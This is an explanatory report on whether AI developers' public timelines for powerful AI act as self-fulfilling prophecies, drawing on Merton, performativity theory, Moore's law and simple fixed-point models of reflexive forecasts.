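# Self-fulfilling effects of AI developers' announced timelines

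## What AI developers announce about the pace of progress

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often say publicly when they expect far more capable systems to exist, sometimes naming a year or a month. Investors, governments and rival companies can respond to these announcements in ways that speed the work up or slow it down. An announced date may therefore help to cause the progress it describes, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make depositors withdraw their money until the bank does fail. Sociologists call this kind of prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. People also sometimes act on a prediction in ways that keep it from coming true.

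In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent the White House its advice for a national AI plan. When Anthropic summarized the advice on its website, it added a date: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." In a livestream that October, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spoke of capable "AI research interns" by September 2026 and a "fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028" (OpenAI, 2025).

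### What the dates refer to

Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI", its own term, for the White House as a system with four abilities. It would match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It could use everything a person uses for digital work, including text, video, a mouse, a keyboard and a web browser. It could work on a complex task by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking questions as a good employee would. It could also run laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools over a digital connection. Other companies mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for something similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that term "hugely overloaded" in remarks that TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quoted, and gave the date for an automated researcher instead.

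In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described a more capable system in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and better at computer-based work than the most capable people, with millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic kept Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2025, but the list it sent to the White House doesn't mention copies or speed. A system could therefore meet the 2025 description on time and still fall short of the 2024 one.

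OpenAI's two terms are narrower. *Research acceleration* (2026), the post in which OpenAI declared its September goal met, defines a research intern as a system that people can direct through well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Pachocki said the automated researcher would be able to deliver larger research projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) added that it could set its own research questions.

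Automating AI research leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI might soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors," according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic cautioned at the same time that the industry had not reached that point, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*.

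A self-fulfilling announcement depends on people hearing a date and changing what they do, whereas recursive self-improvement is done by machines and would continue even if nobody outside the company knew about it. The two are easy to confuse because both involve progress leading to more progress, and they can also occur together. If an announced date brings in the money that pays for an automated researcher, that researcher's work may then bring later dates forward.

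The money mostly buys compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and these need so much electricity that companies often measure compute in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic projected in its submission that training a single leading model would take around five gigawatts by 2027. In the same livestream as the research dates, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at a little over 30 gigawatts and about $1.4 trillion over many years. He added that OpenAI would need much more if the research went as he and Pachocki expected.

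In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems get predictably better when developers add compute and training tasks, a regularity researchers call scaling laws. If that holds, people can make AI milestones arrive sooner by spending more, though it is less clear how much sooner. OpenAI's researchers treat compute as only one constraint on progress, and they expect the parts of research that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks as the rest speeds up.

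### Forecast, target and planning assumption

People who attach a date to a capability may be giving a forecast, a target or a planning assumption. A forecast is what the speaker thinks will happen, and it can be judged by the evidence and the outcome. A target is a date or capability that the speaker is working to reach. A planning assumption is something people take as given when making plans, whether or not they believe it.

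Business forecasters have long complained that companies confuse forecasts, plans and goals. The textbook chapter OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible, and goals as "what you would like to have happen." Suppose a shop expects to sell 100 coats this winter. The manager orders 120, because a lost sale costs more than an unsold coat, and tells the staff to aim for 130. The forecast is 100, the planning assumption 120 and the target 130. These numbers can differ without anyone in the shop being confused or dishonest, but an outsider who hears only "130 coats" may mistake the target for what the manager expects. OTexts' *Key principles* classes the stock adjustment as planning, which managers should keep separate from the forecast. It also warns that people who know a forecast will become their target have a reason to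 forecast low.

Forecasts, targets and planning assumptions also go wrong in different ways. If no system with Anthropic's four properties exists by the spring of 2027, the forecast on its website was wrong. A company that misses a target has not done what it intended, and may have tried too little or set an unreasonable target. A planning assumption can be wise even if it turns out false, because its wisdom depends on how likely the case was and how much harm being unprepared would have done.

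During its livestream, OpenAI presented the same dates as targets, planning assumptions and forecasts within a few minutes. Pachocki introduced them as "our internal goals and goal timelines," which makes them targets. He then said, "this is currently how we plan and organize," which makes them planning assumptions. Altman later said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have its intern by September and its researcher by March 2028. This is a weak forecast, since a plausible outcome need not be the most likely one. The disclaimers also mixed targets with forecasts. Altman recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably," which is how people talk about targets. Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them," which fits a forecast better than a goal.

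Journalists differed on whether to describe OpenAI's dates as goals or predictions. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, presents the date as a flat forecast, while The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "targets" the researcher. A columnist at The Information referred to Pachocki's "very specific prediction," and in July 2026 another article there said Altman had "believed" the intern would exist by September. TechRadar's writer quoted Altman saying "Our goal is by March 2028" but later called the same dates his predictions. None of these descriptions is a gross misreading, since each had a basis in what OpenAI had said.

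The wording of Anthropic's date also became firmer as it was repeated. In the 2024 essay, Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026," with ways it could take much longer. He then asked readers to "assume it will come reasonably soon" so that he could discuss what would follow. In the submission of March 2025, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." The website summary cites Amodei's essay as its source but replaces "could" with "we expect," which sounds like the middle of a range, when Amodei had given the early end. Semafor then reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to reach consumers as early as the next year, a claim about products that Anthropic had not made in its submission.

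Anthropic also used the same date in its planning advice to the government. It said that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration" and recommended 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, which makes sense mainly if one plans for the early date. Anthropic later wrote that many recommendations in the government's plan reflected its own. Because Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build powerful AI, a reader could reasonably take its statement as a target as well as a forecast.

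A company can, however, forecast one date and plan for another. Amodei's 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Dario Amodei*, covered whether Anthropic was buying too little compute for its own timelines. A developer that thinks powerful AI is probably two years off may still order chips as if it were four years off, because ordering too early could ruin the company.

### The bank and the comet

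The American sociologist Robert Merton named the idea that a prediction can make itself come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) asks readers to imagine the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is sound, and much of its money is in a form it can pay out quickly. Its president notices factory workers queuing before their usual payday, because a rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Each depositor tries to withdraw his money before the others do, the lines grow, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent.

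Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that changes how people behave. Their new behaviour then makes "the originally false conception come true." Most writers now use the term more loosely, for any prediction that comes true at least partly because people acted on it. The looser sense is more practical for dated predictions, since nobody could establish in March 2025 whether "late 2026 or early 2027" was false.

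Merton discussed the reverse case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". It is now more commonly called a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails at least partly because people changed their behaviour in response to it. For example, a warning of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because it sends drivers onto other roads.

Robert Merton's 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" contrasts a bank run, which depositors can cause by believing that a sound bank is insolvent, with the return of Halley's comet, which predictions do not affect. AI progress partly resembles both. People build the systems and decide how much to spend and how fast to go, so their beliefs can affect progress. But a power station takes years to build, and a research problem does not get easier because investors think someone will solve it by March. A sudden shift in belief therefore could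 not produce an automated researcher in the way that it can destroy a bank in two days.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the concept, notes that the bank was invented. The example therefore illustrates a mechanism without showing how often it operates. Merton's evidence came from American trade unions. White unionists excluded black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of black workers had little choice but to take work during strikes, which the unionists saw as confirming their opinion. Merton reported that black strikebreakers virtually disappeared where unions admitted black workers. This comparison shows that exclusion led to strikebreaking, rather than the reverse. A claim that an announcement fulfilled itself needs similar evidence of what happens when people do not act on the belief.

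Without such a comparison, a forecast that comes true is weak evidence of foresight. Merton warned that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" that he had been right all along. If powerful AI arrives in early 2027, no one will be able to tell from that alone whether Anthropic predicted it or helped speed it up.

### Who reacts, and what developers can say in reply

An announced date can speed up or slow down AI development by influencing investors, governments and rival developers. Investors who believe in a near date may invest sooner, which pays for compute and brings the date closer, while those who have seen earlier dates slip may hold back and delay it. Governments may respond by making it easier to build data centres and power plants, or by restricting the training of new models, which would push the date back. Rival developers may hurry to avoid coming second,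 which speeds up the whole field, or they may slow down because they conclude that the contest is lost or too dangerous. Merton described a similar rivalry in 1948, in which two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each responds to the other's arms build-up with its own, and the stockpiles help to bring the war about.

A developer whose announcement has self-fulfilling effects can defend it as a neutral forecast. On this view, the company reports what it sees in the evidence, as an astronomer would, and what others do with the report is up to them. Amodei writes in this spirit that those closest to the technology should "simply tell the truth about the situation humanity is in." Altman likewise justified sharing OpenAI's dates by saying that the public has an interest in knowing them, and a company that kept such expectations to itself would leave everyone else less prepared.

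A developer can also say that the date is only a planning assumption. The company has to hire people, order chips and prepare safety measures under uncertainty, so it picks a date to plan around and is open about its choice. Pachocki's remark about how OpenAI plans fits this defence, as does Amodei's habit of writing essays that assume an early arrival. The developer need not think the date likely, whereas the neutral-forecast defence requires it to be the speaker's honest best estimate.

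## When a forecast counts as self-fulfilling

If OpenAI has an automated researcher by March 2028, the announcement may have helped to bring it about, or OpenAI may simply have predicted well. An announcement has a self-fulfilling effect when it meets three conditions:

1. Uptake: people believed the announcement or acted on it.
2. Direction: their actions moved the outcome towards what the developer had announced.
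3. Dependence: without the announcement, the outcome would have come later or not at all.

### Testing the conditions on hard cases

Suppose an engineer writes "March 2028" on a piece of paper, locks it in a drawer and turns out to be right. The forecast does not meet the uptake condition because nobody read it, so it had no effect.

A forecast can also attract attention without anyone reacting to its content. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. The number would have been too high, but editors cover the prediction because they think it will interest readers, and their coverage makes up the shortfall. Harel excludes this case because the editors never considered whether the prediction was true. Similarly, a livestream might bring a company investors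 just by making it better known. If the livestream would have raised as much money without a date, the date did not contribute to the funding.

Harel requires people to believe the prediction. That is too strict for financial markets, where an investor may think a 2028 date is absurd and still buy shares because they expect other people to believe it. The investor is still responding to the date, so the purchase counts as uptake in this report.

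A self-defeating prophecy does not count as self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome less likely. In an example that Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, farmers believe a forecast of a wheat glut and plant something else, so the glut never comes.

Dependence is the hardest condition to establish, because a forecast and its outcome can have a common cause. A barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it. Similarly, a developer may see strong results from an unreleased model and announce an early date. Investors may respond with more money, but if the model was already close to the forecast system, that system would have arrived at about the same time without the announcement. In the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs calls this an "inductively derived prophecy", in which the belief follows reality. He distinguishes it from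 a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else.

When a company announces a target, its own plan may cause both the announcement and the outcome. OpenAI's staff would presumably have worked towards March 2028 even if the company had never mentioned the date in public. The announcement's effect is therefore the difference between what happens and what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the same plan private. The computing commitments that Altman listed in the livestream already existed, so the livestream cannot have caused them, though earlier announcements may have helped to secure them.

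Researchers in some other fields have separated the effect of a belief from its accuracy. In experiments that Biggs reviews, psychologists picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 percent of those pupils later scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, compared with the 50 percent expected if the teachers' beliefs had no effect. Outside experiments, however, teachers' expectations mostly matched how pupils had already performed. Biggs also found little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's invented bank run, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. These findings are weak evidence about the size of any effect in AI, but they are a reason not to assume that an accurate forecast caused its own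 success.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, points out that a prediction is not self-fulfilling in the traditional sense if the event would have happened anyway. An announcement can therefore attract investment without being self-fulfilling. Suppose one investor pays for a data centre because of the date OpenAI announced, but another investor, who ignored the date, would otherwise have paid for it in the same month. The announcement then changed who paid for the data centre but did not affect the outcome.

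A forecast of when a technology will arrive can be self-fulfilling even if the technology is certain to arrive eventually, because without the forecast it might have arrived on a different date. The table below shows some possible effects of announcing that a system will exist by March 2028.

| Arrival without the announcement | Arrival with the announcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | February 2028 | Faster progress, and a forecast that is right because of it |
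| 2031 | 2029 | Faster progress, but the forecast is still wrong |
| January 2028 | November 2027 | Faster progress, though the forecast would have been right anyway |
| February 2028 | February 2028 | None |
| February 2028 | 2030 | Slower progress, and a forecast that is wrong because of it |

A developer might forecast a system for February 2028 that would arrive in 2031 without the announcement. The announcement makes the forecast correct only if it brings the arrival forward to February 2028. Bringing it forward to 2029 is still a self-fulfilling effect, because the system arrives closer to the announced date. People preparing for the technology would then have two fewer years, which matters whether or not the forecast was correct.

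### Why the prophecy need not be false at first

Merton also required the prophecy to be false at first. Many psychologists have kept this requirement, as does the 2011 review *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. It works well in the classroom experiments, because the experimenters chose the pupils at random and so knew that the teachers' belief had no basis.

In other cases, it is often unclear what "false at first" would mean. Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs therefore writes "false or arbitrary" where Merton wrote "false". A belief is arbitrary in this sense if a different belief would have created a different reality.

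Philosophers of science reached a similar position when discussing "reflexive predictions", roughly those that affect the events they are about. Writing in 1963, Buck saw no clear sense in which a prediction of a single event could be false at one time and true at another. He proposed comparing a published prediction with the same prediction kept private. It counted as reflexive only if it would be true in one case and false in the other, and if people believed it and acted on it. He also required something abnormal or unexpected about its publication or the consequences.

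In 1973 George Romanos dropped most of Buck's conditions. He called a prediction reflexive if the way someone formulated and spread it was a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec finds this still too narrow, because Romanos wanted publication to be sufficient for the result, and in social life it rarely is. He imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide. Smith is almost certain to win. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones is now almost certain to win, but Smith still has a chance of about one in a thousand, so the broadcast did not guarantee Jones's win. Kopec calls a prediction "weakly reflexive" if publishing it changes the probability of the event.

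Kopec's version suits AI developers, who seldom give a date without a hedge. Amodei's statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" would still have been true if such systems had been unlikely by then, but it could have made them more likely. A developer may also have allowed for the reaction to its announcement when choosing a date. If OpenAI picked March 2028 because it expected investors to respond, its forecast may have been correct from the start, even though its fulfillment depended on the announcement.

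Harel brings back a version of Merton's requirement by applying it to theories instead of single predictions. A theory that yields a new wheat forecast every year may be wrong until farmers start to believe it and right afterwards. Harel prefers this approach because scientists can observe that change, but not what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. His objection to counterfactuals is serious, but his alternative needs a series of forecasts with known outcomes. No such series exists for AGI, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. Anyone who asks whether a particular AGI date fulfilled itself therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, and the answer will be uncertain.

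Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. In a bank run, depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound, when their own withdrawals caused the failure. British drivers, by contrast, know that they keep to the left only because everyone else does, so Biggs does not count their behaviour as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This requirement would exclude many AI investors, who know that their money pays for the systems they expect. The three-part test omits it because their money speeds up the work whether or not they understand this.

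Kopec also worked out how strongly a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. Three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if her theory is right and a 1/4 chance if it is wrong, so X's victory is three times as likely if the theory is right. If she announces her prediction and this persuades B to vote for X, then X is certain to win if the theory is right and has a 1/2 chance if it is wrong, so the ratio falls to two. If the announcement guaranteed X's victory, the ratio would be one, and the victory would be no evidence for or against the theory.

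In other variants, the announcement strengthens the evidence, or even turns a correct prediction into evidence against the theory. So self-fulfilling forecasts don't always make forecasters look better than they are. In the simplest case, though, the more OpenAI's announcement helped produce an automated researcher by March 2028, the less the researcher's arrival would show about OpenAI's foresight.

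### Performativity

Sociologists of finance study similar effects under the name performativity, the capacity of a description, model or theory to change the thing it describes. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied sentences that perform an act instead of reporting one. For example, a registrar creates a marriage by pronouncing a couple married. In the 1990s the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, arguing that economists help shape the economy they study. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, took this up in his work on financial markets. MacKenzie (2006) wrote in *Is Economics Performative* that to call economics performative is to argue that "it does things, rather than simply describing" a reality outside it.

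The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objected to this use of Austin's term. A registrar's words are part of what makes a couple married, whereas an economic theory affects a market only by changing how people behave. AI announcements involve both kinds of effect. When OpenAI says "our goal is March 2028", it sets a public goal just by saying so, but the statement can help bring about the automated researcher only by influencing what people do to build it.

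A company that defines its own milestone and judges whether it has reached it, as OpenAI did with its research intern, could in principle make a forecast come true by loosening the definition. That would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the technology would not have changed.

MacKenzie distinguished several grades of performativity, which Marti and Gond (2018) explain in *When do Theories Become Self-fulfilling*. In generic performativity, people use a theory. In effective performativity, their use of it affects the world. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the theory makes the world more like it. Each grade is a subset of the one before. MacKenzie also described counterperformativity, in which using a theory makes the world less like it.

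MacKenzie's main example was the pricing of options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price for a limited time. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option ought to cost. Traders used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and Black sold them sheets of calculated prices. By buying the cheap options and selling the expensive ones, traders pushed prices towards the formula's values. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that the formula succeeded partly because of this trading and partly because the market changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, rather than because it described price patterns that already existed.

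The close fit ended with the stock market crash of 1987. Biggs recounts that traders lost money as they learned that the model underestimated how much share prices could move. MacKenzie thought that option theory might even have contributed to the crash. Portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the theory, had some large investors selling as prices fell. This would be a case of counterperformativity, because use of the theory would have helped cause the kind of sudden price jump that the theory assumed does not happen.

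AI announcements easily meet the generic grade, since journalists, investors and officials quote them all the time. In *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006), the sociologist Kieran Healy objected that calling a theory performative is true but not very interesting if it means only that the theory is part of a social practice. The effective grade requires that somebody act differently, for example by investing a year earlier. Marti and Gond distinguish this from symbolic use, in which people cite a theory to justify what they are doing anyway. A minister who already wanted new power stations and quotes Anthropic's date in a speech about them is using the announcement symbolically.

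An AI announcement would reach the Barnesian grade if it passed all three parts of the test, and it would be counterperformative if it led to restrictions that delayed the system. The Barnesian grade is much harder to establish for a date than for a pricing formula, because the first automated AI researcher will arrive only once, while researchers could repeatedly compare Black and Scholes's formula with market prices.

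### Do theories succeed because they are true?

Management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss think that writers on performativity exaggerate the power of belief. When a theory lasts, they think, it is usually because it is at least roughly true. In *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds* (2009), they argue that the worlds social scientists can create are "bounded by ex ante realities", meaning facts that hold before anyone adopts a theory. Their two main examples are objective reality and human nature.

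They were arguing against Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, whose *How and why theories matter* (2009) sets out the opposing view. These three accept that a theory becomes self-fulfilling only if people know about it and are free to act on it, social and physical arrangements change to match it, and its supporters have the power to make those changes. They think economic theories often meet these conditions.

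The history of option pricing partly supports both sides. Traders moved prices towards the formula, but a formula with no relation to the real risks would have lost them money, and they would presumably have stopped using it. MacKenzie rejected the claim that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it, calling it "crude".

Felin and Foss's objection is stronger for AI than for options. Buyers' and sellers' beliefs can change an option's price directly because the price is whatever they agree on, but investors cannot make a research method work by believing in it. An AI announcement can therefore be self-fulfilling only to the extent that a lack of money, effort or permission is holding progress back.

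Marti and Gond agree with Felin and Foss that belief has limits, but ask why only some theories reshape practice. They criticize the field for a "success bias", because most studies look only at theories that did reshape practice. In their model, a new theory first leads some people to experiment. The experiments then produce results that fit the theory but that most people did not expect. These results persuade the doubters, and common practice changes.

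Their model has six conditions that affect whether this happens. People are more likely to experiment if they have tools that make the theory usable and if the theory has powerful early backers. Surprises are more likely if outsiders can see the results and if nobody acts to cancel them out. Practice is more likely to change if people are already unhappy with it and if those already convinced explain the results to the rest. D'Adderio (2018), in *Performing theories, transforming organizations*, criticised the model as too linear and warned against studying a theory apart from the people and tools around it.

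Marti and Gond illustrate their model with socially responsible investing, but it also applies fairly well to AI. Developers have benchmarks and scaling laws that investors can use to turn vague expectations into calculations. They also have very rich backers, and millions of people can try each new AI model. The most doubtful condition is the absence of counteracting behaviour, because regulators, local opponents of data centres and sceptical investors can all offset some of the effect.

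### Moore's law

Moore's law is probably the best-known technological forecast that people call self-fulfilling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who then directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled roughly every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would mean about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

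It is easy to show that people acted on Moore's law. As Sarma and colleagues describe, the American Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s, and companies, investors and governments planned research and spending around these roadmaps. A chip maker can produce a new generation of chips only when its many suppliers of machines and materials are all ready. With a shared schedule, each supplier knew when the others would need its part.

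There is also good evidence on the direction of the effect. In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. This fear gave firms a reason to spend whatever it took to keep up, which pushed the industry towards the forecast. Moore had co-founded Intel and knew the business as well as anyone, but his testimony is weaker evidence than a comparison with an industry that had no such law.

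Dependence is less clear. For much of its first decade the trend continued without any industry roadmap, and few people yet thought of it as a law. Smaller components were cheaper and faster, so companies had good reason to shrink them regardless of what Moore wrote. This looks like a common cause, with the same technical and commercial facts producing both Moore's forecast and the progress he forecast. The 1975 revision also suggests this, since Moore changed the law to fit the industry. The roadmaps may well have made later progress faster and more regular by coordinating suppliers. But there is no chip industry without Moore's law to compare with ours, so nobody can say with confidence how many years the law saved.

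Belief in Moore's law was not enough to keep the industry on schedule. Companies still wanted to keep up, and doing so was still worth a great deal of money, but physics and cost had made it harder. In the mid-2000s processor speeds stopped rising as they had, because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power and the chips became too hot. Manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. The cost of a leading factory rose to many billions of dollars, and the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty around 2000 to three. In 2015 Intel said that its doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years.

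The comparison with Moore's law is probably weakened by differences between the two kinds of forecast. Moore extrapolated a quantity that engineers could measure, so they could check every year whether they were on schedule. A timeline for an automated researcher predicts when AI will reach a threshold that the developer itself defined, and the leading developers are rivals without a joint roadmap. However, a few AI companies and their investors can redirect very large sums quickly, so AI may respond more to expectations than the chip industry did.

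### Recent papers on AGI

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AGI, but they mostly assert that announcements affect progress without testing whether they do. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts "drive funding, attract talent, and signal regulatory urgency", which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their only worked example is Moore's law. They do not compare companies or periods with different forecasts, or estimate how much sooner AGI might arrive because of optimistic ones. They also write that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation.

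Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI attracts investment because the promises made about it are too grand and distant for anyone to check. He calls this "deep hype". The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters, so it documents their promises but can't show that those promises caused the investment. His account also fits a vague promise of AGI better than it fits OpenAI's dates, which people can check fairly soon.

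In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely compares two 2024 essays, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. He finds the same rhetorical moves in both, such as disclaiming the role of prophet while making prophecies and presenting AGI as the next step in a long history of progress. Barkett calls the essays performative because a chief executive who publishes such a vision helps establish his company's authority over the technology's future. He acknowledges that his method cannot show how audiences received the essays, so his findings do not establish even uptake.

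In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Jedlička draws on Merton, Callon and MacKenzie but stresses that people may resist a future they have been told to expect. He criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over while society hardly reacts. He argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology exists, and that the conflict could slow or even reverse AI's spread. He uses historical cases to illustrate how this might happen, but does not estimate how likely resistance is or how long it would delay the technology.

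## How a public forecast can allow for its own effects

A developer that expects people to react to its announcement can try to allow for the reaction when it chooses a date. Some economists once doubted that this could work. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of research on such effects. Correcting the forecast does not seem to help. If a developer thinks that announcing eight years would bring in enough money to finish in seven, it could announce seven instead. But that date may bring in even more money, so the corrected forecast would need correcting too, and so on without end.

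### Why a correct forecast can still exist

Two papers published in 1954 concluded that at least one public forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it, provided that the reaction is continuous and bounded. A reaction is continuous if a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded if the outcome always stays within fixed limits. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied price forecasts and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

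For AI timelines, let A be the number of years a developer announces and T the number of years the system actually takes. Since T depends on A, we can write it as T(A). A forecast is correct if

T(A) = A.

Mathematicians call a value of A that satisfies this equation a fixed point.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a drawing, which also works for timelines. Suppose A and T both lie between 0 and 20 years. Draw a square with the announced years along the bottom and the actual years up the side, and a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Forecasts on the diagonal come true. The line showing how people react has to start on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and end on the right edge, which is on or below it. The line must therefore touch the diagonal, unless it jumps or leaves the square.

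If every system took exactly one year longer than its developer announced, no announcement could be correct. The actual development time would vary continuously with the announced time, but an announcement of 20 years would lead to an actual time of 21 years, which is outside the square.

The argument shows only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, and the forecaster may have no way to find any of them.

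### When an early date speeds up the work

Consider a simple reaction in which

T = 2 + 0.6A.

Suppose an AI system takes at least two years to build however optimistic people are, and each extra year in the announced timeline adds 0.6 years because investors and staff feel less urgency. The 0.6 is the feedback strength, which is how far the real date moves when the announced date moves by one year. Both numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the feedback strength for AI.

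If the developer announces 3 years, the system takes 3.8. If it announces 8, the system takes 6.8. Only an announcement of 5 is exactly right, because 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.

Suppose that without any announcement, people would expect the system in 8 years, and acting on that expectation would lead to its arrival in 6.8. If the developer announces 3 years, the system arrives in 3.8, which is 3 years sooner than without the announcement but 0.8 years later than forecast. If the developer announces 5 years, the system arrives in exactly 5 years, 1.8 years sooner than without the announcement. Announcing 8 years changes nothing, because people already expected that, and the system arrives 1.2 years earlier than forecast.

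A forecast's accuracy is not evidence that it had no effect on the outcome. Of these three forecasts, the only one that did not affect the outcome was wrong, and the one that was exactly right changed the date by almost two years.

In this example, Morgenstern's endless corrections converge on 5. A developer that starts with a forecast of 3 and keeps replacing it with the result gets 3.8, then 4.28, then about 4.57. Each step reduces the distance to 5 by 40 percent. The developer could instead find 5 directly by solving the equation.

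### When people react against the date

An early date can also slow the work down, for example by persuading governments to restrict it. Suppose that

T = 9 − 0.5A.

In this case, announcing 4 years leads to an actual timeline of 7, while announcing 10 leads to 4. The feedback strength is −0.5, and the fixed point is 6, since 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 6. A developer can therefore be exactly right by announcing 6 years, even when people react against whatever it announces.

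Corrections that start from 4 give 7, 5.5, 6.25 and so on, alternating above and below 6 and getting closer to it. If people react more strongly, the corrections may never settle. With T = 15 − 1.5A, the fixed point is still 6, so announcing 6 would be correct, but a developer that starts at 5 and keeps correcting gets 7.5, then 3.75, then more than 9. A correct forecast can therefore exist even when repeated correction fails to find it.

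Feedback also affects how wrong a mistaken forecast looks. In linear examples like these, a forecast's error equals its distance from the fixed point multiplied by one minus the feedback strength. The table shows what happens if a developer announces 3 years when only a forecast of 5 years would have been exactly right.

| Feedback strength | Actual years | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6 | 3 years |
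| 0 | 5 | 2 years |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 years |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.1 years |

With strong positive feedback, a developer's forecast can be two years away from the correct one and still look almost perfect. If the developer's announcements provoke resistance instead, its forecast looks less accurate than it would have if nobody had reacted.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) connects the two kinds of feedback with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. In Palacio-Vera's model, a group of only trackers can make a public forecast come true if they fully believe it, even if no correct private forecast was possible, because they learn from the public forecast what to expect of one another and act on that.

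### When two different forecasts would both come true

Suppose investors will pay for a large group of data centres only if they expect the system within 5 years. The system takes 3 years to build with the data centres and 9 without them. So T is 3 if A is at most 5, and 9 otherwise.

If a developer announces that its AI will take 3 years, investors fund its data centres and the AI takes exactly 3 years. If it announces 9 years, investors stay away and the AI takes exactly 9. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, the AI takes 3 years if the developer announces 5, and 9 years if it announces 6.

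The developer in this example could know everything about the technology and its investors and still be unable to work out a single correct date, because the evidence supports both forecasts. By choosing one, the developer settles whether the system arrives in three years or nine, so it is hard to call the announcement a neutral forecast. Nobody could detect this choice from the developer's later record, because either forecast would have turned out exactly right.

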